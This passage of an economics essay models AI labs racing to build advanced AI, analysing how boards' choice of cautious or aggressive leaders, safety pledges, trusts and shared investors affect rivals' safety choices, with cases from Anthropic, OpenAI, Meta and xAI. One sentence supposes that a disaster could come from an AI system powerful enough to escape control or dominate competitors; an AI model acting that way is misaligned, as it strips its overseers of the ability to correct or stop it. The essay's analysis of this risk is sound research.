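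As in the product markets, the owner's gain comes from the rival's response. If lab 2 had kept its safety at 0.50, a leader who insisted on full safety would have won one race in eight and halved the owner's payoff to 0.125. A milder leader, who chose 0.6, would lower the payoff only slightly without a response, from 0.25 to 0.243. With a response, the payoff would rise to 0.277, because lab 2 would raise its safety to 0.56. When lab 2 responds, the owner's payoff keeps growing as lab 1 becomes safer, until lab 1 reaches full safety. The leader doesn't need to make any promise, because one with an enmity of 0.27 or less would choose full safety in this race out of conviction.

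A leader with an enmity of 2 would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. This leader wins 63% of races, but only 29% of those wins are safe. Lab 2 also cuts its own safety to 0.43 to keep up. The owner gets 0.185, about a quarter less than with a leader who shares the owner's aims, and the probability of disaster rises to 0.65.

### Why a believable promise slows rivals

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar conclusion about caution using a different model. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI.

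When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring disaster. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms keep racing. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

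The same article reports that if one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and the whole group can end up better off. A firm that expects a fast rival loses a lot by spending on safety, because each month of delay makes it more likely to come second. Against a slower rival, the same spending reduces its chance of winning by less. The firm also has more reason to make its system safe, because that system is now the most likely to arrive first.

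Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a government project that puts safety ahead of speed could lead private firms to behave more cautiously. Such a project resembles a private lab whose leader is known to be cautious, although a government can absorb losses that a lab's shareholders might not accept.

The promise would have to be believable, and rivals would have to expect some gain from winning. Above the critical number of firms, they no longer do, so they may have little reason to spend the extra time on safety. The paper therefore claims only that commitment devices improve welfare in some environments. It does not discuss choosing a leader as such a device, so applying its result to appointments is an inference.

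Choosing a cautious leader has one practical advantage over an agreement between labs, which is that a board can do it without coordinating with rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, he argues that labs would at least need a waiver from competition law, because the authorities might otherwise treat a collective slowdown as collusion.

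### Each owner would rather the other went first

In the second row of the table, owner 2 does nothing and gets 0.54, while owner 1, who appointed the cautious leader, gets 0.33. Lab 1 gives up speed in every race, while Lab 2 gives up less speed, wins two races in three, and is also safer when it wins. The soft manager in the price example had the same lopsided effect.

Suppose each board can choose only between a leader who shares its aims and one who always chooses full safety. If the other lab's leader shares its board's aims, a board gets 0.33 by appointing the fully safe leader and 0.25 otherwise. If the other lab's leader always chooses full safety, a board gets 0.54 by appointing a leader who shares its aims and 0.50 otherwise. Each board therefore does best by free riding on the other lab's caution. In the research race with leaders who would never stop, the owner who appointed first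 had the advantage. Here the owner who waits has it, but if both wait, each is back at 0.25 and half of all races end in disaster.

A cautious leader who responds to the rival is harder to exploit. A leader with an enmity of 0.5, as in the last row of the table, chooses full safety if the rival does, but lowers safety to 0.8 if the rival lowers it to 0.7. If one lab has this leader and the other owner appoints someone with an enmity of 1, the two labs settle at safety levels of 0.78 and 0.68. The owner with the tougher leader then gets 0.41, less than the 0.50 from appointing the same kind of leader as the other lab. Neither owner gains by switching to any other enmity, so two owners who care only about their own lab's success can both appoint softer leaders and have a completely safe race.

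That result is fragile. If the leaders' enmity is 0.4 instead of 0.5, each stays at full safety until the rival's safety falls below about 0.91. The other owner can then appoint a slightly tougher leader who lowers safety only to that level, and get 0.53. A board would therefore need a leader gentle enough to choose full safety and quick enough to abandon it, and no board can measure a candidate's enmity to one decimal place. The game also has a stable outcome with one fully cautious lab and one free rider, so the model does not determine which of the two outcomes the boards would reach.

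Owners could also lower enmity without choosing an unusual leader. Under a windfall clause, firms promise in advance to share very large profits from AI, so that losing the race is less bad for them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and looks for conditions under which firms would want to join and would then choose full safety. It concludes that early pledges are credible, because firms that later learn more about their competitors would usually still want to be members. The pledge has much the same effect as a softer leader, and rivals can read its terms.

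### Investors with stakes in several labs

Some investors already have a low enmity because they also own part of a competing lab. An investor whose stake in lab 2 is half the size of its stake in lab 1 gains half as much from lab 2's success as from lab 1's, which is an enmity of 0.5 in the model. An investor with equal stakes in both labs has an enmity of 0 and cares only that one of them wins safely.

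An investor who owns 10% of each lab does not face the free-riding problem. When lab 1 alone appoints a leader who always chooses full safety, the two owners' payoffs add up to 0.88, compared with 0.50 when both leaders share the aims of owners who hold a stake in only one lab. The investor's share rises from 0.05 to 0.088, and it doesn't matter to the investor that most of the improvement comes through lab 2. If such an investor chose lab 1's leader, it could pick someone who shared its views exactly, and rivals, founders and the lab's other shareholders would still regard that person as cautious.

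Many investors own stakes in more than one lab. NDTV reported in June 2026 that at least 13 of the 31 investors named in an Anthropic fundraising announcement also held stakes in OpenAI, and that many of these shared investors had put money into xAI as well. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had also bought stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides*, Tom Nicholas, a Harvard historian of venture capital, takes this pattern as a sign that few investors are convinced that one company will take everything, or know which company it would be. If second place will be worth something, enmity is below 1 even for an owner with a stake in only one lab.

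Shared stakes matter most for a lab that is behind. When all the labs in the Armstrong model know each other's capabilities, the front lab wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by the second-place lab's enmity. If it took more precautions than that, the second-place lab would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. With a lead of 0.25, the front lab chooses a safety level of 0.25 if the second-place leader's enmity is 1, and 0.5 if it is 0.5. An owner with an enmity of 1 and a stake only in the second-place lab gets nothing in either case, so it has no reason to appoint the leader with lower enmity. An investor who also owns part of the front lab would benefit from the higher safety level.

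This may not make much difference. A minority investor may have little say in who runs a lab, and economists still dispute how far shared shareholders soften competition in other industries. Some shared owners also earn money from the race itself. The Inquirer notes that the technology companies with stakes in both labs have signed large contracts to supply them with cloud computing or chips. A chip maker that holds shares in two labs wants both to survive, but if a cautious leader trained fewer systems, the chip maker could lose more in sales than it gained on its shares.

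### When the careful lab simply loses

A cautious lab helps its owner only if it still wins often enough, and the example above favors such a lab. With μ = 1, differences in capability can be as large as the whole range of safety levels, so a lab at full safety can still win a third of the time. If μ is instead 0.25, cutting corners matters far more than capability. When both leaders share their owners' aims, safety is then only 0.125 and each owner gets about 0.06. A leader who insists on full safety wins 4% of races, so the owner gets 0.04.

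That appointment would benefit the public greatly, lowering the probability of disaster from about 0.88 to 0.17, but the owner would not do well out of it. The owner's best choice is a leader who is more careful than the rival but far from fully safe, at about 0.31. This gives the owner a payoff of 0.085 and lowers the probability of disaster only to 0.74.

A third lab also weakens the case for a cautious leader. With three labs, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, each ordinary leader chooses a safety level of 0.33 and each owner gets 0.11. If one lab goes to full safety, the other two still compete with each other and rise only to 0.48, so the careful lab wins less than 4% of races. Its owner does best with a leader who chooses about 0.44, but this improves the owner's payoff by only 5%, compared with a third when there are two labs. Since several companies are now close to the front, the two-lab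 figures probably overstate what an owner could gain.

The owner's gain also depends on the attitude of the rival's leader. If the rival's leader has an enmity of 2, an owner gets 0.15 from a full-safety leader, slightly less than the 0.16 from a leader who shares the owner's aims. A moderately cautious leader does slightly better than either, but the gain would be even smaller or disappear against a rival leader who would never stop.

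More fundamentally, the result depends on the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that any competitor's system can. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and a catastrophe occurs if anyone exceeds a threshold that nobody knows in advance. The risk therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. A player with tighter restrictions than its rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level. The player who most wants to win determines how low the risk can go.

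Appointing a leader who cares less about winning would achieve nothing in this model if the rival's leader were more eager, because the new leader would match the rival anyway. A leader who was certain to hold back would leave the owner worse off. In Polborn's two-player example, each player values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and a stronger system gives a fairly large advantage. His formula gives a 6.7% risk of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium. If one lab's leader stuck to restrictions that carried a 5% risk, the rival's best choice would be 6.1%, by a calculation that is not in the paper. The careful lab's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 36%, and its owner would lose more from that than it would gain from the small drop in danger.

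An aggressive leader would not help the owner either. If one leader valued winning twice as much, the risk would rise to 12% and the other lab would loosen its restrictions to match, leaving the odds of winning even. With these numbers, an owner can do no better than to choose a leader who shares the owner's aims.

Whether Polborn's assumption or that of Armstrong and colleagues better fits an AI race depends on how a disaster would happen. If the main danger comes from the first system powerful enough to escape control or dominate its competitors, the winner's care matters most, and a careful lab protects everyone whenever it wins. If several labs' systems are dangerous at once, the least careful lab matters most. Polborn also found that two competitors are usually worse than several, because a small advantage is less likely to win a crowded contest. He later found, with Bueno de Mesquita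 and Dziuda, that a more fragmented industry is more dangerous, so the effect of adding labs also depends on the model.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and claims that the shared catastrophe cancels out of the decision to race. If a disaster would be equally likely and equally bad whichever side won, it gives no reason either to race or to wait, and only the fear of coming second affects the decision. The paper is about states, and assumes that the loser would forfeit its sovereignty. The danger doesn't cancel out in the Armstrong model, because a lab's own precautions change the probability of disaster when it wins. A board would therefore want to know whether rival leaders believe that their own care affects the risk. Leaders who think disaster depends on luck, or on how hard the problem is, have no reason to respond to a careful competitor.

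Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed at every moment instead of choosing it once. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and whenever the more capable firm is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome when each firm bases its speed only on the current state of the race. If the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep pace with safety research instead. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable.

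A firm can also pause on its own and benefit from the rival's wish to avoid disaster. This suggests that a cautious leader is most useful at middle levels of risk, where the labs could end up either racing or slowing down and rivals are looking for signs of which it will be. At low risk the rival would overtake the cautious lab, and at high risk even leaders who cared only about profit would have reason to slow down.

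Fudenberg and Koh found that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Hidden progress would also make appointing a cautious leader riskier. If a lab slowed down, its board might not learn that a rival had kept going until the rival released its next system, and by then the lab could be too far behind for its caution to influence anyone.

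## The view that choosing a leader commits a lab to nothing

An appointment can change a rival's behaviour only if the rival knows what the new leader will do and believes that the owner will allow it. Economists have questioned whether either condition holds for more than thirty years. If their objections apply to AI labs, rivals have no reason to respond to the appointment, and an owner does best with a leader who shares the owner's aims.

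### When rivals cannot see the contract

In the quantity example, the price was 40 minus total output and each unit cost 10. When everyone could read the contracts, both owners put a weight of 0.4 on profit, and each earned 72. If the owners instead keep their contracts secret, each manager can only guess at the other's incentives.

Firm 2's manager still expects firm 1 to produce 12, so he produces 12 as well. Firm 1's owner can secretly raise the weight on profit to 1. Firm 1's manager then cuts output to 9, the price rises to 19, and the owner earns 81 instead of 72. Firm 2's owner has the same incentive, so the 0.4 contracts do not last.

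If both managers care only about profit, each produces 10 and each owner earns 100. If firm 1's owner secretly switches to 0.4, its manager produces 13 while firm 2 stays at 10, so the price falls to 17 and the owner earns 91. The same switch made publicly earns the owner 112, because firm 2 sees it and cuts its output to 8. An owner whose rival can't see the contract loses money by tilting it in either direction, so both firms return to producing 10 and earning 100.

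Secrecy helps these owners, who were in a prisoner's dilemma, but it hurts owners whose firms compete on price. In that example both owners chose a weight of 2, both firms charged 30 and each owner earned 200. If one owner secretly went back to a weight of 1, that owner's manager would charge 25 and the owner would earn 225. Once both owners do this, the price returns to 20 and each owner's profit to 100.

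The AI race in the previous section works like the price example. If two boards each appoint a leader with an enmity of 0.5, the race is completely safe and each board gets a payoff of 0.50. But a board that could privately order its leader to lower safety to 0.82, while the other lab expected full safety, would get 0.54. If each board suspects the other of doing this, both labs end up at a safety level of 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster.

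Katz (1991) proved a general version of this result in *Game-Playing Agents*. He showed that contracts outsiders can't see don't change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes, where nobody gains by changing only their own choice. The proof assumes that owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that everyone knows a contract exists that solves the ordinary problems of managing an agent, such as getting him to work hard.

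Katz expected these assumptions to fail in most real cases. When they do, contract terms that an owner writes only to motivate a manager or share risk with him may also commit the owner in dealings with rivals. Suppose a lab pays its chief executive mostly in share options because the directors can't judge the daily work. The options are worth a great deal if the lab wins the race, and at worst nothing if it fails. A rival that hasn't seen the contract can still guess that it includes options and expect the leader to take risks, even though the board never meant to intimidate rivals.

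Pay is not always secret. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* quotes Scalera and Zazzaro (2008), who point out that many countries require listed companies to disclose what their managers earn. It also reports Katz's objection that these disclosures give the amounts paid but not the rules that determined them. A large bonus could have rewarded a lab's leader for finishing early or for delaying a risky release. A privately held lab may disclose neither the amount nor the rule.

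### When rivals can see who got the job

Rivals usually know who leads a lab even if they know nothing about the leader's contract. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, argued that this can be enough for delegation to influence rivals. In their example, a proposer offers to divide $6. A low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and a high offer does the reverse. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder acting without a delegate would accept $1 rather than get nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer.

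Now the responder hires an agent under one of two contracts. A tough contract pays the agent for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, and a weak contract pays the agent for accepting either. The proposer sees the agent but not the contract. A high offer earns the proposer $1 for certain, while a low offer earns $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough. The proposer should make the high offer if the chance of a tough contract is at least 80%.

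Koçkesen and Ok think the proposer should expect a tough contract, because nobody would pay an agent to do what they would have done themselves for free. They prove that the same reasoning holds in a large class of games in which players move in turn, as long as the agent is cheap enough. Fershtman and Kalai had already found cases, in *Unobserved Delegation* (1997), in which delegation benefits the owner even though the rival doesn't see it. The benefit depends on whether the owner gives the agent incentives or instructions, whether the players may meet again, and how likely the rival is to find out about the delegation.

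Katz's result still applies to the quantity example, because the two managers choose at the same time and the game has only one equilibrium. Koçkesen and Ok's argument requires a rival who moves first and fears what the agent will do next. The research race with a prize of 100 and a cost of 60 comes closer to meeting that condition, because a rival has to decide whether to stay in before it finds out whether the other lab's leader would ever give up.

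Rivals also learn less from a lab hiring a leader than from a player hiring an agent in the bargaining game, because every lab has a chief executive. They would learn something only if the board passed over an obvious candidate for an unusual one, or paid a lot to get that person. Koçkesen and Ok let only one side delegate, whereas every lab's board chooses a leader.

### When rivals see imperfectly

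Rivals get some information about a leader, but some of it is wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, found that even a slight error in what a rival observes can destroy the advantage of committing first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, used such a game, modelled on two firms that choose how much to produce. Firm 1 chooses a large or a moderate output. Firm 2 receives a report of that choice and either gives way by producing little or holds its ground. The first number in each cell is firm 1's payoff.

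| | Firm 2 gives way | Firm 2 holds its ground |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 produces a lot | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Firm 1 produces a moderate amount | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the report is always right, firm 1 produces a lot, firm 2 gives way because it then earns 2.40 instead of 0.80, and firm 1 earns 4.80. Now suppose the report is wrong one time in a hundred. If firm 2 is certain that firm 1 will produce a lot, it will treat any report of moderate output as a mistake and give way. Firm 1 would then do better to produce a moderate amount and earn 6.40, so firm 2 can't be certain that firm 1 will produce a lot. In the only equilibrium where both firms make a definite choice, firm 1 earns 3.20, the same as if it had not moved first.

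Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on excluding choices made partly at random. In this game, with a 1% error, there is also an equilibrium in which firm 1 produces a lot 99% of the time. Firm 2 always gives way after a report of large output, and about half the time after a report of moderate output. Firm 1 gets about 4.78, keeping almost all of its original advantage. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that at least one of the commitment outcomes usually survives a small error, however many players there are.

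Huck and Müller tried the game on economics students in Berlin, who played five rounds against different opponents. When the report of the first mover's output was wrong 1% of the time, 13 of the 20 first movers chose the large output in the first round and 19 did in the fifth. When it was wrong 10% of the time, 7 did in the first round and 14 in the fifth. Experienced players' behavior was closer to van Damme and Hurkens's prediction than to Bagwell's. But these students knew how often the report would be wrong, and no lab knows how often it misreads a rival's leader.

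Firm 2 may also have to pay to see what firm 1 has chosen. If firm 2 already expects large output, paying to check seems pointless, but once it stops checking, firm 1 can do as it likes. *The Fragility of Commitment* proves that even a small cost of observing the first mover removes the value of commitment in many standard games. That value returns if players are less than perfectly rational, which may be why everyday commitments seem to work better than the theory allows.

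### When the owner can change the deal

Koçkesen and Ok assume that nobody rewrites the contract once the game has begun. Suppose the responder has hired a tough agent and the proposer makes the low offer anyway. The agent is supposed to refuse, which would forfeit $1. The responder and the agent would both gain by cancelling the contract, accepting the dollar and sharing it. A proposer who expects this makes the low offer and gets $5.

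*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) explains why the problem is general. To change a rival's behaviour, a contract must require the owner and agent to do something they would regret if the rival ignored the contract. They would then have a reason to renegotiate, and if they can do so freely, the contract has no strategic effect.

Making a contract public doesn't help if the owner can then change it in private. In the quantity example, firm 1's owner could announce a weight of 0.4, wait for firm 2 to plan to produce 8 units, and secretly restore the weight to 1, earning 121 instead of 112. But if firm 2 saw the change before choosing its output, it would produce 10 units and firm 1's owner would earn only 100. An owner who can change the contract only publicly and with enough notice for rivals to react therefore has no reason to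 change it.

Commitment can also survive if something hinders renegotiation. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's model, the party who isn't playing can't see what the rival did. Similarly, a lab's chief executive might ask the board to drop a safety promise, saying a competitor has pulled ahead. If the board can't check this, it may suspect an excuse and refuse. Even then, commitment survives only in some games.

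Gerratana and Koçkesen also describe other obstacles identified in earlier work. Dewatripont (1988) studied a firm that signs a contract with a labour union to keep a competitor out of its market. The firm later learns something that the union doesn't know, which makes renegotiation harder, so the contract may deter the competitor. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) let a principal announce a contract publicly and then revise it secretly, before the agent learns something relevant and decides whether to quit. Whether the announcement still matters depends partly on whether the competitors' actions are strategic substitutes or complements.

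### Character as against contract

Most of this theory concerns pay schemes, which an owner can change in private. An owner can't change a leader's character that way, and rivals can study a leader's history without seeing a contract. Choosing a person should therefore commit an owner more firmly than choosing an incentive scheme.

The owner can still pay the leader to behave differently. Suppose firm 1's manager has no bonus plan but enjoys selling as much as if his contract put a weight of 0.4 on profit. If the owner couldn't influence him, the owner would earn 112, as with a public contract. Now suppose the owner can secretly pay him to sell less, he values his pay and his enjoyment of selling equally, and firm 2 expects such a deal. A calculation that extends Fershtman and Judd's model then gives an output of 12 units for firm 1 and 9 for firm 2. The owner earns 108 and keeps 105.75 after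 paying the manager 2.25 to sell less.

That is still more than the 100 an ordinary manager would bring, so in this example the leader's character keeps about half of its strategic value, while a secret contract keeps none. Character would keep more of its value if the leader cared little about money. Many AI leaders hold strong beliefs about the technology, and a board would find it hard to buy them off. But the board could still overrule them, withhold money for computing power or dismiss them.

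### What rivals can learn about a lab's leader

A rival deciding whether to slow down mainly wants to know whether the other lab's leader would ever stop. It learns little from public statements, because leaders of every kind gain from making the same ones. In the two-lab race of the previous section, a leader who always chooses full safety raises the rival's safety level to 0.82 and gives the owner a payoff of 0.33. If the leader convinced the rival of this but secretly chose a safety level of 0.70, the owner would get about 0.43. Because the owner gains more from the pretence, a sensible rival will discount the claim. A lab trying to scare competitors out of a research race likewise has reason to say it will never stop, whether or not that is true.

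Past decisions are harder to fake. A lab that holds back a finished system gives up sales and may fall behind, and a leader who only pretended to be careful would mind those losses more than one who meant it. But outsiders can't always tell why a release was late. The system may have failed its tests, or the lab may have lacked the chips to serve customers. Rivals also can't see what a lab has built and kept to itself.

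Aggressive leaders should find it easier than cautious ones to convince rivals of their type, because evidence of aggression is easier to come by. A lab that orders an enormous data centre spends a lot of money publicly, and a leader who releases a system soon after a competitor does has shown how they respond to pressure. A leader shows a willingness to stop only when stopping would hurt the lab, and by then rivals have already made most of their own decisions. A pause taken with a comfortable lead is weak evidence of what the same leader would do with a competitor a month behind.

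Published safety policies seem firmer than statements because they set out in advance what would make a lab stop, but a lab can revise them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the best known, sets out the safeguards the company considers necessary as its models become more capable. It used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

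Dario Amodei had run Anthropic since its founding and still ran it after the change to its pledge, so a rival that had judged the company by its chief executive would have seen the same person in charge. Anthropic had made the pledge to itself and could withdraw it without any competitor's or customer's agreement. The theory of renegotiation predicts that a company will drop such a promise once keeping it is no longer in its interest.

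The change doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders had become less cautious. A leader who is careful when ahead and unwilling to fall behind resembles the leader with an enmity of 0.5 in the race model, who responded to the rival's choices and so was harder to exploit. But rivals did learn that a cautious leadership may treat a written promise to stop as conditional on its rivals' actions, even if the promise didn't say so.

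Anthropic also made the change openly. A lab that quietly ignored its own policy would have left rivals relying on a promise that no longer held. A policy that a lab could weaken only after several months' public notice would be closer to a commitment, because competitors could respond before the lab gained anything from the change.

### Charters, trusts and what owners can undo

An owner who doubts that a leader can bind the lab might try to bind it by law, most simply with a clause in the company's charter that forbids it to race. But the people who have to keep the clause can usually also remove it, because directors and shareholders can amend a charter together and a court would probably let them. Handing control to a non-profit moves the decision to another board, which can also choose not to enforce the rule.

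Harsher penalties conflict with other people's interests. A lab might promise to delete its models if it ever took the lead, but its creditors would object to losing the assets that secure their loans, and a government that considered the models important to the economy or national security would probably step in. A more robust design might issue most of the company's shares to a trusted outsider, without votes, and give those shares votes if the lab began to race. A court might accept this more readily because the outsider would own the shares from the start. But the outsider would then hold a fortune that grew with the lab's success, and could be persuaded that racing was justified this time.

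All of these designs need a clear definition of racing. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the details settled case by case. OpenAI would have had to judge for itself whether a competitor's project was careful enough and close enough to qualify, when it had the most to lose by saying yes.

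A trust can commit a lab more firmly if its members have nothing to gain from giving way. Gerratana and Koçkesen cite Bensaid and Gary-Bobo (1993), who found that in some games a renegotiable contract still commits its parties if they can't compensate each other with money. Trustees who own no shares and are barred from accepting payment for their consent would be in roughly that position. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it gave trustees with no financial stake in the company the power to elect a growing share of its board. But it also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

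A leader can be harder to remove than a charter clause. OpenAI's directors found this in 2023, when they dismissed their chief executive and had to take him back within days. This helps an owner who wants rivals to believe that the lab will stay aggressive, because a popular founder can carry on against the board's wishes. A cautious leader depends more on other people's cooperation. Researchers who want to move faster can leave for another lab, and investors can refuse to put in more money until the board appoints someone else. They are most likely to do so when caution is making the lab lose its lead, which is also when a rival would most need to believe that the caution will last.

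## The view that lab leaders are not chosen for their effect on rivals

Owners may not choose lab leaders for their effect on rivals, even if the choice could influence what rivals do. Most of the people who run the leading AI labs founded them, and some control enough votes that nobody could replace them. On this view, whether a leader races or holds back depends on who starts labs, who joins them and which ones attract money. Rivals may still respond to a leader's character, even though no owner chose the leader for that purpose.

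### Labs whose leader answers to few people

At Meta, the owner and the leader are nearly the same person. Mark Zuckerberg founded the company, chairs its board and runs it as chief executive. He holds about 60% of the votes, according to Meta's proxy statements, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings while Meta pushed back, until it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue. In 2025 Zuckerberg chose Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead Meta's AI research. But he can overrule Wang at any time, so rivals have to judge what Zuckerberg will do.

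Elon Musk is in a similar position at xAI. He founded it in 2023, and SpaceX, the rocket company he also runs, bought it in February 2026. SpaceX has since listed its shares, and The Straits Times reports that the listing concentrated power with Musk. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners in 2024, after leaving OpenAI, and became its chief executive the following year. The company is private, so it has to disclose little about who could remove him.

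Owners who lead their own labs could still delegate in Schelling's sense by handing control to someone they could not overrule. Zuckerberg, Musk and Sutskever have all kept control.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, is the most conventional case. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's board can replace Pichai, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so an owner could pick a lab leader for his effect on rivals. Pichai put Hassabis in charge in April 2023, when Google merged its two AI research groups a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pichai said the merger would speed up Google's progress. But Hassabis had urged caution about AI in a Time interview that January, which made him an odd choice if Google wanted an aggressive leader to frighten its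 competitors. He was also the obvious candidate because he already ran one of the two groups.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board did try to replace its leader. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money while the non-profit's board kept control. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in that company but could not tell the board what to do, as Confino (2023) reported during the leadership crisis. Under its charter, OpenAI's main duty is to humanity.

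On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, told Sam Altman, the chief executive, on a video call that the board was dismissing him and would announce it shortly. This account comes from 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article that draws on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but it gave no examples.

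Four of the six directors had made the decision: Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day, after the others had removed him as board chair. Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, but the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch.

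Reuters reported that week that the directors had also approached Dario Amodei about taking over OpenAI and merging it with Anthropic. Amodei turned the merger down, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), which also notes that he and six colleagues had left OpenAI over disagreements about safety. The directors were therefore willing to put someone with a reputation for caution in charge. But the merger would have absorbed one of OpenAI's closest rivals, so the offer is weak evidence of whether they wanted a leader who would affect how rivals behaved.

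On the Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. OpenAI's employees were already signing a letter that called on the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs. Murati signed first, although she had earlier told the board about problems with Altman's management, and Sutskever signed three days after dismissing Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

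On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair. An independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had led to his dismissal. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute exactly what happened (*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, 2026).

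If the review is right, the best-known attempt by an AI lab's board to change its leader had nothing to do with how rivals would react. It also failed, because OpenAI's directors had the legal power to choose its leader but could not run the lab without its researchers. Microsoft had no vote, but it could make the researchers' threat to leave believable by offering to employ them.

According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that letting the company collapse would be consistent with its mission. Directors who believed this still had little to gain by holding out, because the same people would have kept building the same technology at Microsoft, where the board had no say.

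The outcome might have been different with another board, since the directors told the staff almost nothing and clear evidence of misconduct might have won some of them over. It might also have been different with another leader, since few chief executives could persuade nine in ten of their employees to threaten to resign.

### Who could replace OpenAI's leader now

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Delaware's attorney general said that only the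 Foundation can remove them. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group, interprets the right to remove them as one that others may share.

Either way, the Foundation has the legal power to choose a leader with rivals in mind, but it is less clear that its directors would use it. Altman sits on the Foundation's board, as OpenAI's *Our structure* shows. Transformer described the two boards as virtually identical at the time of the restructuring, and the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

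Recent appointments suggest that OpenAI has chosen board members for reasons other than their effect on rivals. In July 2026 it named the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY to its boards while considering a stock market listing in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). In September the OpenAI Foundation's board added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

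The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but Altman or someone he designates makes the initial decision that it is safe enough. Altman was still chief executive on 1 December 2026, when Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) covered his message for the anniversary of ChatGPT's launch. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing The Verge, described Brockman as running daily operations by August, after several senior executives had left. A rival trying to predict OpenAI's behaviour from its leader's character would therefore need to study both men.

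### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has a board of seven directors that selects and oversees its chief executive. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the company's seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect three directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters.

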